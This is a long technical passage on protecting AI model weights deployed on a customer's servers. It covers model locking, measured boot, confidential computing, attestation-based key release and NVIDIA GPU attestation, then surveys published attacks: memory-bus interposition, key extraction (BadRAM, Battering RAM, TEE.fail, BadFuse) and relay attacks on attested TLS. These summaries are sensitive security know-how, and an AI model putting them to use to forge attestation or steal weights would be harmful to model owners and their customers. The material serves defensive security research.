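AuthNet lost more of its protection. After fine-tuning on STL10, another set of everyday photographs, its ResNet network scored 48.74% on CIFAR-10 without the secret, up from 21.70%. Cai and colleagues regard AuthNet as robust to fine-tuning because the network still did worse without the secret than with it. But the fine-tuned network also scored 79.85% on STL10, which might be good enough for a thief who wanted it for that related task. In another test, an attacker with 2% of the training data found a substitute secret that gave a larger network 66.54% accuracy, compared with 74.54% with the real secret. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre that has worked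 on tying networks to industrial machines through PUFs, calls fine-tuning a major threat to models that are only partly encrypted.

A fully encrypted model gives a thief no useful starting point for fine-tuning, so the thief has to guess the key. How long that takes depends on the fingerprint used to make the key. The clock count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Clifford and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds of processor time to try each value on their small encrypted network, so trying them all would take about three and a half days on one processor. With their more elaborate methods, wrong guesses produce plausible weights, so the thief has to run the model after each guess, and trying every value would take between two and five weeks. A large model would slow the thief down much more, but a 256-bit key from an SRAM PUF would make guessing infeasible.

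Clifford and colleagues also tested "soft" locks, which don't use a secret. They adjusted a network to work normally on chips that support one way of compressing its weights, and to fail if someone compressed them differently for other chips. Retraining undid some of these locks in about five passes through the data, but other locked networks never fully recovered. A thief could also imitate the missing hardware feature in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. The slowdown would make it harder for a competitor to sell the model cheaply, but it wouldn't stop someone who only wants to use it.

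#### A thief with a working device

These tests mostly assume that the thief has the model but not the device, whereas a dishonest technician at the hospital has both. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues showed that someone who has HPNN's published weights and can query a licensed device can work out the secret from its outputs, even if the chip never reveals it directly. They conclude that this style of locking is insecure. Fine-tuning was the wrong test for HPNN because it measured how hard it is to do without the secret, not whether an attacker could recover it from the device.

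EdgePro has a related weakness. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can read the device's memory at any time, but the device has to put the secret values into the network whenever it runs, so the attacker can presumably read them there unless the hardware shields that part of memory. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that the locks don't protect against someone with physical access to the authorised hardware. Published locks may also need more hostile testing than they have had. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers on AI that runs on users' own devices, found that half the defences but only about a quarter of the attacks concerned theft of models or other intellectual property.

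The size of the hospital's model is a further problem. HPNN, EdgePro, AuthNet and M-LOCK were designed for small networks, mostly image classifiers, and Cai and colleagues say that AuthNet would need a new way of putting the secret into text. A hard lock should still work on 140 gigabytes of weights, because encryption works on any file. Decrypting a network of about ten million weights took as little as 0.3 seconds. At that rate, 70 billion weights would take about half an hour of processor time, and the wait would be shorter if the server divided the work among many processors. But if the company encrypts the whole model, it doesn't have to derive the key from a fingerprint. It can use an ordinary random key and release it only after the hospital's hardware has proved its identity with a signature.

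## Hardware attestation and the release of decryption keys

Engineers call this arrangement key release. The company can send the encrypted weights to the hospital by any route, because a copy is useless without the key. It gives the 32-byte key only to a machine that proves its identity and the state of its software. This is the strongest binding in use today. A client certificate shows who is asking for the weights, while this proof also covers the software that will handle them.

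### Keys in hardware and measured boot

The proof needs a signing key that stays in one piece of hardware, where even the hospital's own staff can't copy it. Many computers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which generates private keys and signs with them but is designed never to reveal them. A chip maker can also build a secret into a processor by permanently setting microscopic fuses during manufacture.

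The proof also needs a reliable record of the machine's software. A computer starts in stages, in which a small built-in program loads a bootloader and the bootloader loads the operating system. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it and sends the hash to the TPM. Software can't write directly to the TPM register that holds these measurements. It can only add to it, and the TPM then computes

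new value = Hash(old value ‖ hash of the next stage).

The register's final value depends on each stage and the order of the stages. Suppose a technician at the hospital installs an altered operating system that copies the weights to a USB drive. The bootloader records the altered system's hash before that system runs, so the register no longer matches the approved value. The altered system can add more hashes, but it can't feasibly find one that restores the approved value.

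Measured boot records the software without blocking any of it, and the record is only as reliable as the first stage, which nothing measures. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a description of remote attestation from the body that sets internet standards, gives an example in which the first stage sits in read-only memory and somebody such as the manufacturer vouches for it. It also notes that a TPM depends on other components to take the measurements.

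A TPM doesn't protect the weights once the machine is running, because whoever controls the operating system can read an ordinary program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The most relevant kind here is the confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key. The host's operating system and administrators never get that key. AMD and Intel server processors offer this feature as SEV-SNP and TDX, respectively. The processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the result with a key tied to the chip.

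### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation into three roles. An attester produces signed evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the example, the hospital's server is the attester and the company is the relying party. The company can run its own verifier or use someone else's. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, part of a guide to its container software, describes using NVIDIA's attestation service to check GPUs.

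A verifier depends on endorsements and reference values from other parties. An endorsement, such as a manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key, is the basis for trusting the hardware's signature. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, which are typically hashes of approved software.

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting an AI model as one use of attestation. A device maker's service checks a protected environment in the customer's device and, if the check succeeds, releases either the model or the key to an encrypted copy. They count the customer among the possible attackers.

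Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport model", the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a result and shows that result to any relying party. In the "background-check model", the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work for a machine that deals with many services, but the result can go out of date if someone changes the machine's software, so a company releasing a valuable key has good reason to check again each time.

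### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity

The GPU is a separate chip from the main processor, so it has to provide its own evidence. NVIDIA has not published the full design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the H100 works from patents, open-source driver code and messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip. The process runs as follows:

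1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware, the software that runs the chip itself. It then mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key pair, called the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
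3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They belong to NVIDIA's root authority, the GPU's product type, the authority that enrols individual devices, the device identity key and the attestation key.
4. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could have supplied a false one. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
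5. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved hashes for those versions, checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU has failed.
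7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The fused key ties the report to one chip, and the comparison in step 6 ties it to approved firmware. As with client certificates, an outage at NVIDIA could keep the hospital from starting its model if the verifier requires a response to its revocation check.

A successful attestation report from the GPU doesn't identify the program or AI model using it. The company therefore also needs the processor's report on the virtual machine, which has to cover the program.

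The GPU must also keep the hospital's administrators out of its memory, which it does mainly by blocking access from the host machine. Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier by reading all of the about 4.2 million positions in a window onto the H100's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in protected mode. Gu and colleagues couldn't find out what all 1,042 do and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

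Attestation evidence is less complete for models that run on several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a server with eight B300 GPUs connected by a shared switch, which the host machine manages. The customer can check the processor and each GPU, but the evidence doesn't yet cover the switch's management software or the routes it has set up.

### Releasing the key to the hospital

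The *KBS Attestation Protocol* sets out how Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running software in TEEs, releases secrets. KBS stands for key broker service, the program that decides whether to hand over a key. Suppose the company runs a broker and stores the model's key there. It has also written a small loading program for the hospital's server and recorded the program's hash as a reference value. Each time the hospital starts the model, the two sides go through these steps:

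1. The hospital's server starts the loading program in a confidential virtual machine. The program connects to the broker over TLS and checks the broker's certificate, which prevents an impostor from posing as the broker and supplying a false key.
2. The broker sends a random number *r*, which the evidence must cover. This prevents anyone from reusing evidence that the server produced last month, before somebody altered its software.
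3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It computes *d* = Hash(*r*, temporary public key), and the processor signs a report that contains *d* and the virtual machine's measurements. The virtual machine also collects the GPU's report. Because the processor's signature covers the temporary public key, an administrator who relays the messages can't substitute another key.
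4. The broker passes the evidence to the verifier, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values. This excludes simulated hardware, altered software and firmware versions that the company no longer accepts.
5. The broker applies the company's access rule. This prevents the clinic, whose server may be just as genuine, from getting the key to the hospital's model.
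6. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it. Any other machine that handles the reply, including the hospital's host system, sees only encrypted data.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in its own protected memory. This prevents a technician from reading the weights in ordinary memory or on the connection between the two chips.

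The measurements in step 4 must cover everything that could expose the weights. In Confidential Containers, the verifier checks the virtual machine's base software, a policy that lists the permitted programs, and the program's hash. NVIDIA's *Attestation* recommends a further policy that limits the requests the host machine can make to the virtual machine. Without it, approved software might still carry out a harmful request from the host.

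The verifier also needs assurance that the two reports come from the same server. Birkholz and colleagues describe "composite devices", in which one component collects evidence from the others and attests to the whole. Here, that component is the virtual machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) goes further, presenting a research prototype in which the virtual machine and an H100 attest each other.

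#### Tying the key to one machine

Reference values usually describe a type of machine, so any genuine server with the right GPU and the approved loading program would match them. If the company released the key to every such server, an impostor could rent one, run the company's program on it and use a working copy of the model without paying for it, even though the weights would stay inside the TEE.

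The rule in step 5 therefore has to name the hospital as well as the type of machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices instead of trusting everything a manufacturer makes. They consider this important because physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so a machine on trusted premises may deserve more trust than the same machine elsewhere. The company could record the hospital's device certificates at enrolment, but would have to update the record whenever the hospital replaced a GPU. It could also require the hospital's client certificate along with the hardware evidence.

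After a successful check, the broker issues a token for later requests. A thief could copy and present this token but couldn't read the reply, because the broker encrypts each secret with the temporary public key specified in the token, and the matching private key stays in the TEE.

Key release also gives the company some control over the hospital's copy. If the contract ends, the broker can refuse to release the key the next time the hospital starts the model, which makes the encrypted files on its disks useless. A virtual machine that is already running still has the key, so the loading program would have to renew its permission at regular intervals and shut down if the broker refused.

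The weaknesses announced in December 2026 also affect this protocol, because its temporary keys can be elliptic-curve keys, such as P-256. Someone who recorded the broker's reply and later broke the temporary key could recover the model's key and then the weights. The company can guard against this by sending the reply over a TLS connection that uses ML-KEM and ends inside the virtual machine.

### Where to keep the key

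The Confidential Containers project provides a free set of programs called Trustee, which includes the broker, a verifier and a store of reference values. The model's owner can choose which machines to run it on. By default, Trustee refuses requests from clients that haven't presented valid evidence from a TEE.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes the large cloud providers' own versions, including AWS Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines. Some cloud key services can restrict decryption to TEEs with approved measurements, so the model's owner doesn't have to build a verifier. The hardware protection differs between providers. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that Nitro Enclaves depend on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX treat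 the hypervisor as untrusted.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | Someone who takes over the owner's cloud account can change the rule |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | A stolen cloud account can't change the rule | The owner has to protect the keys, check attestation correctly and secure an outside connection |
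| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Some TEEs lack permanent storage, which makes this hard to build |

The cloud service's weakness is authorisation. An intruder with the company's administrator account could change the rule to permit decryption outside the TEE, and the service would then release the weights without any hardware evidence. Running the broker on the company's own machines suits the hospital's case better, since the hospital's server isn't in a cloud. RAND designed its two highest security levels to withstand leading state-backed hackers, and these levels effectively require the third option.

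Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. An intruder who broke in at any other time would be unable to request the key.

### What AI companies have proposed

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed extending this protection to the chips that run its models. GPUs would prove that they were genuine, weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI presented this as a goal that needed research and investment, calling the technology "nascent" and its success "far from given". An OpenAI job advertisement, *Hardware platform security architect*, refers to the company's trusted computing requirements, which suggests that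 it is working on such systems but not that it has deployed them.

The paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) gives a more detailed design. A generic loading program gets the encrypted weights, presents its evidence to a key service and decrypts the weights inside a TEE. The program contains no secrets, so the AI company can let its customers and the cloud provider read the source code. If the build is reproducible, each of them can compile the code and confirm that the result's hash matches the one in the attestation report.

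The design can even restrict the model's own developer. A company could train a model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that its staff never had a readable copy. It could also train the model on well-protected ordinary machines, encrypt the weights, and then destroy the readable copy. The paper offers principles for designing such systems and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

### What companies have deployed

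NVIDIA now supplies software for the hospital's situation, in which a proprietary model runs on the customer's own servers. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists its Confidential Containers design, which uses Trustee's protocol to release keys, as generally available from May 2026. NVIDIA says its closely related design for virtual machines lets the model provider keep exclusive control of the weights on the customer's premises.

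The software works with several GPUs, including the H100, H200 and B200. Every GPU in the server must run in protected mode, and customers can't split a GPU among several virtual machines. The hospital needs two H100s for its full model, and NVIDIA supports more than one H100 only if a single virtual machine gets all the GPUs in the server. Companies can try the protection for free but need a licence to use it in production. Red Hat sells a version of the same design, though its support for confidential GPUs is still a technology preview.

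NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names some users of the technology. Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, and the security company Fortanix use it to keep weights and recordings encrypted. These are the clearest public claims that anyone uses this hardware to protect weights, but they come from the company that sells it and don't include the number of models or customers involved.

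Other deployments aim mainly to protect users' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that hides prompts and responses from whoever operates the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting weights as separate goals, because a system can keep a patient's questions secret while storing the weights unencrypted on an ordinary disk. A company that wants to protect both must also control the key that decrypts the weights.

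### How much speed the protection costs

Two studies in 2026 measured how much performance is lost to confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight B200s. Yin and Wang used B300s and a smaller card, the RTX Pro 6000. The table shows how much the protection reduced processing speed.

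| Study | Hardware | Task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Generating text with MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models with 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Generating text with various models on the vLLM software | 13–27% |
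| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 | Generating text on vLLM | About 10% |

Both studies attribute the delays to moving data and instructions between protected chips. The GPU still calculates at almost full speed, and Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal rate. Copying data from the processor to the GPU slowed from 55.48 to 11.26 gigabytes per second. At those rates, the hospital's 140 gigabytes would take about 12 seconds to copy instead of 2.5.

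Frequent small instructions are more of a problem, because protection adds a fixed delay to each one. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a single instruction took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In an artificial test that imitated text generation, each step involved about 181 instructions. Protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them once and sent them as a group.

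Software explains much of the difference between the studies. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured speed losses of 35 to 39% when running a popular program unmodified and under 1% after tuning. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, from 287 seconds to 8.4 by moving the data through several protected channels at once. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages.

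The hospital could probably expect a small performance loss if it used well-tuned software. Its model would fit on one B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so it would avoid the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests included a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, close to the size of the hospital's. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds to start a virtual machine on their AMD system, which matters little for a server that runs for weeks.

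### Checking a property of secret weights

Attestation can show that a server is running a file with a particular hash, but not whether the file is any good. The company can solve this for the loading program by publishing its source code, but it can't publish the weights. Suppose a health regulator wants to know whether the hospital's model passes a set of medical safety questions, and the company won't give the regulator a copy.

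Imamura proposes running the audit itself inside a TEE. The auditing program is public, so the regulator can inspect it and calculate its measurement *m*. The company loads the secret weights *W* into the TEE, along with public test settings *C*. The program computes *h* = Hash(*W*), runs the test and obtains a verdict *V*. The hardware then signs a report:

*R* = Sign(hardware key, *m* ‖ Hash(*h*, *C*, *V*)).

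The company gives the regulator *R*, *h*, *C* and *V*, but not *W*. The regulator checks that the signature came from genuine hardware, that *m* matches the public program, and that *C* describes the right test. If the company changed the verdict or the settings afterwards, the hash in the report would no longer match. The regulator then knows that the weights with hash *h* produced the verdict *V*.

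This doesn't show that the hospital uses those weights. To show that, the hospital's server has to include the same *h* in its own attestation, and a report on the virtual machine's initial contents won't include it if the weights arrive later. The prototype by Bodea and colleagues offers a way to do this, because it measures the model and any adapters and includes their hashes in the attested identity.

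Imamura designed the method to work with any secret file, including a language model's weights, but demonstrated it only on code, running Bandit, a program that looks for security flaws in Python code, inside an Intel TEE. Testing a 70-billion-weight model would also require a GPU in protected mode, and the regulator would have to check the GPU's evidence.

A company could also run many audits and present only the favourable results, so Imamura advises the party relying on the audit to specify the settings in advance. Even then, a pass shows only how the model did on that test. A badly designed audit could leak information about the weights through its verdict, so the company should inspect the program and the settings before loading the model, and limit the verdict to something short, such as a score.

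## How hardware proof can be forged or borrowed

A broker can safely release a model's key in return for attestation evidence only if the signing key has never left the chip, the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, and the approved software protects the weights. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found ways for each of these conditions to fail.

### When the signing key leaks

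The company's broker can't inspect the hospital's processor, so it relies on an attestation report, which only a genuine processor should be able to sign. Someone who extracts the signing key from a processor can write a false report describing a protected virtual machine, sign it and present it from an ordinary computer. The broker would then hand over the key that decrypts the model, and the 140 gigabytes of weights would be readable outside any TEE.

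Signing keys can leak because of the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch the memory can tell when a value repeats, and may be able to work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer, deterministic method raised the amount of memory a processor could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The hospital's model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so this kind of deployment became possible only with the newer, weaker encryption.

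Attacks on server memory have become cheap. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier cost estimate of about $170,000 and did their own work for under $1,000. The Battering RAM attack, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed hardware costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) puts the cost of BadRAM, an attack by some of the same researchers, at under $10.

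The table compares these attacks with two others, WireTap and BadFuse. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Physical, or in some cases only control of the operating system or firmware | Firmware update |
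| WireTap (2025) | Intel Xeon, third generation (SGX) | Physical | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel Xeon, third generation (SGX), and AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Physical | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generations, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Out of scope |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC, third generation | Control of the operating system and firmware | No action needed |

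BadRAM let an attacker fake AMD's attestation reports, but it was less effective against Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek reports that SGX stopped the attack from altering or replaying encrypted data, though the researchers could still see which parts of memory a program wrote to. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes a fix that checks the memory when the server starts and records the result in the attestation report, so a verifier can refuse any server that has not passed the check.

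Battering RAM got around that check. De Meulemeester (2026), one of its developers, describes using it to forge attestation reports on fully updated AMD systems and to extract a key that Intel uses for SGX attestation. Chuang and colleagues then took an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's status system rated as up to date. Intel's attestation for SGX and for virtual machines relies on the same small SGX program, so the stolen key could sign false reports for both. The team also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

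#### Borrowed GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running their work without any TEE protection. They presented genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU.

The verifier relies on the virtual machine to show that the processor's and the GPU's reports come from the same server. Once the processor's key has leaked, a fake virtual machine can present any GPU report it can get as coming from the same server. Checking both the processor and the GPU on the hospital's server therefore gives the company little more assurance than checking the processor alone.

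#### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

AMD says it plans no mitigation for Battering RAM or TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the statement of which attackers the product is meant to resist (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so it could not easily fix the problem anyway.

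The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer renting a server in a guarded data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the provider's locks and staff. It is much less reassuring when the verifier accepts any genuine processor, because an attacker can then buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation report.

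The hospital's case also falls outside the threat model. The company wants to keep the weights from the hospital's own technicians, who can open the server in their machine room. AMD and Intel expect whoever operates the server to provide its physical security, but here the company is guarding against the operator too. Encrypted memory still stops a technician who has only an administrator's password, but the company needs further protection against one who is willing to tamper with the hardware.

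#### Extraction by software alone

BadFuse is harder for AMD to exclude from its threat model, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted, without opening the machine, the secret that a third-generation EPYC processor uses to derive its attestation keys.

AMD had designed those keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each firmware version *v*, numbered from 0 to 255, gets its own key, which the processor derives from a root secret. In simplified form,

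seed(*v*) = Hash applied 255 − *v* times to the root secret.

The seed for version 20 takes 235 hashes to compute and version 21's takes 234, so someone who breaks into version 20 and steals its seed can't work backwards to the seed for version 21. If the company requires at least version 21, the thief's forged reports fail.

The root secret starts the chain, so anyone who has it can calculate the seed for every version. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the processor's security chip, then exploited a second flaw that left the root secret poorly protected. AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. This is unconvincing because AMD's fix for that flaw relied on the versioned keys that BadFuse defeats. The faulty start-up code is also permanently built into the chip. A cautious company would stop releasing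 keys to third-generation EPYC servers.

Some claims of this kind deserve more scepticism. In August 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that a root key for Intel's SGX had been extracted. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had used flaws it had already addressed, on systems that lacked current fixes and one of its recommended protections. Requiring recent firmware can exclude machines like these, but it would not have excluded the Intel server in TEE.fail.

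AMD's attestation keys are also elliptic-curve keys. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 extend to the curve AMD uses, someone might be able to calculate a private attestation key from its public certificate without touching a server.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An impostor can also use another machine's evidence without forging anything. Suppose instead that the company's program connects to the hospital's server, checks the server's evidence and then uploads the weights. An impostor who intercepts the connection might fetch fresh evidence from a genuine protected server and pass it to the company, which would then check one machine and send the weights to another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

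A random number in the evidence doesn't prevent this, because the impostor can pass the company's number to the genuine server. The evidence has to be tied to the connection itself. Protocols that try to do this by combining attestation with TLS are called attested TLS.

#### Losing the server's name

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. This evidence describes only a type of machine and its software, so it lacks the hospital's name, which the certificate would have given. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different server that produces equally good evidence.

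Sardar (2025) notes that the other server may be in the same data centre or a different one. An attacker who had tampered with one badly guarded server could therefore divert connections to it that were meant for well-protected servers. The company can counter this by checking the hospital's certificate as well as the evidence, provided that the server's certificate key is safe.

#### Testing whether the evidence fits the connection

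In a second analysis, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*) looked for relay attacks, in which an impostor passes on another machine's evidence. They started from a version of attested TLS that already resisted diversion and used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for ways an attacker could break a stated security property.

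They asked whether the evidence was tied to each of three secrets that a TLS connection produces:

- the shared secret that the two sides compute from their temporary keys
- the key that encrypts the rest of the opening exchange, or handshake
- the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards, which in this example would be the weights

Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. Four used a single value, such as the client's random number or the server's public key, and three used combinations of values. All seven were insecure. The researchers conclude that evidence exchanged only during the handshake may never be firmly tied to the key that encrypts the data.

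An impostor can copy a random number or a public key, so in their view the evidence must include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. If the impostor has one connection to the company and another to the genuine server, the two connections have different secrets, and the genuine server's evidence won't match the secret on the company's connection.

However, the attack is hard to carry out. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in the Cocos AI system, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the genuine server uses for TLS. This might be possible through physical access or flaws that leak data from the processor. Sardar and colleagues add that a faulty random number generator could make the key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could make them return poor random numbers while signalling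 success. The attestation report would still be valid, because it confirms which public key the virtual machine supplied but not how that key was made.

Sardar and colleagues note that this flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for BadRAM, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison. Their list gives no scores for WireTap or TEE.fail, although both exposed attestation keys, and the relay attack may itself need a hardware attack to get the temporary key.

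Some verifiers had simpler faults. In August 2026 the makers of Cocos AI disclosed that their software could accept AMD evidence even when the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty. Such evidence could be used with any connection.

#### Proposed repairs

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides already share a secret that the evidence can include. Privasys, which makes confidential computing software, switched to this method in September 2026. The draft standard had been withdrawn in July, and its successor keeps attestation during the handshake but adds another round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later round may prevent relay attacks but see no reason to keep the earlier one.

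They listed two systems as still vulnerable in September 2026: Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's AI system. In *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Damore identifies the second as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp.

The paper on session attestation presents another repair, TLSLatch, which ties evidence to the state of the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. It works with existing applications and certificates. The tests used a server with a Hygon processor and three kinds of client. The IETF, the body that sets internet standards, has also formed a working group on attested TLS. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, says it is the IETF's first with formal analysis in its charter.

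Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw affects one way of tying attestation to a connection and does not mean that confidential computing is broken. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is sound. Sardar and colleagues formally analysed servers that attest to clients and make no claim about other arrangements. In the key release protocol, the hospital's server attests as the client. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key in the evidence, so an impostor who only relays that evidence can't read the reply. The impostor could read it if the matching private key leaked from the virtual machine, so this arrangement also depends on the machine's memory staying secret.

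### Approved software that has flaws

If the company's loading program has a bug that exposes the weights, even perfect evidence from the right machine won't reveal it, because the company approved the program with the bug in it.

The measurements may also leave something out. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substitution of one packaged program for another. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw's severity as 9.0 to 10.0. Shen and Qin describe an earlier case in which the host supplied configuration tables that the boot measurements did not cover. Takekoshi and colleagues showed that a malicious host could use these tables to run its own code inside the virtual machine, and in both cases the evidence would have looked normal.

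Flaws also turn up in the processor maker's own code. Google's researchers found that an attacker could load malicious microcode (a processor's low-level instructions) into an AMD processor and remove the protection from a virtual machine. AMD issued an update and let virtual machines confirm through attestation that the server has the update.

A firmware update protects the weights only if the company also removes the old version from the broker's approved list. Otherwise, someone who controls the hospital's server could reinstall the old firmware, the attestation report would correctly give the old version number, and the broker would still release the key. But if the company removes the old version promptly, the hospital can't restart its model until it has updated the server, so the company has to choose between risking theft and interrupting the hospital's service.

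### Who could exploit each failure

The table separates three kinds of attacker. The operator could be a cloud provider's administrator or the hospital's own IT staff.

| Failure | Remote outsider | Operator using software only | Someone who can open the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key extracted through the server's memory | Only with a key from another machine, if the verifier accepts any genuine processor | Usually no, though BadRAM sometimes allowed it | Yes |
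| Root secret extracted from a third-generation EPYC | Same as above | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence relayed from another machine | Only with the genuine server's temporary key and a way to intercept the connection | Possible if a processor flaw leaks that key | Possible |
| Flaw in approved software | Only if the flaw is reachable over the network | Often | Often |

TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A maintenance worker who can open the case but has no administrator account would need an accomplice or a separate break-in. At a hospital, one technician may well have both kinds of access.

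Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, and none involved stealing an AI model. A real attack using Battering RAM could go unnoticed, however, because KU Leuven says it leaves no trace. The university names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible sources of physical access.

### Tying evidence to a place or an owner

A processor maker can revoke the certificate for a leaked attestation key only after somebody discovers which key has leaked. Revocation therefore works well against a key that a thief publishes or sells, as has happened with phones, but poorly against one used quietly.

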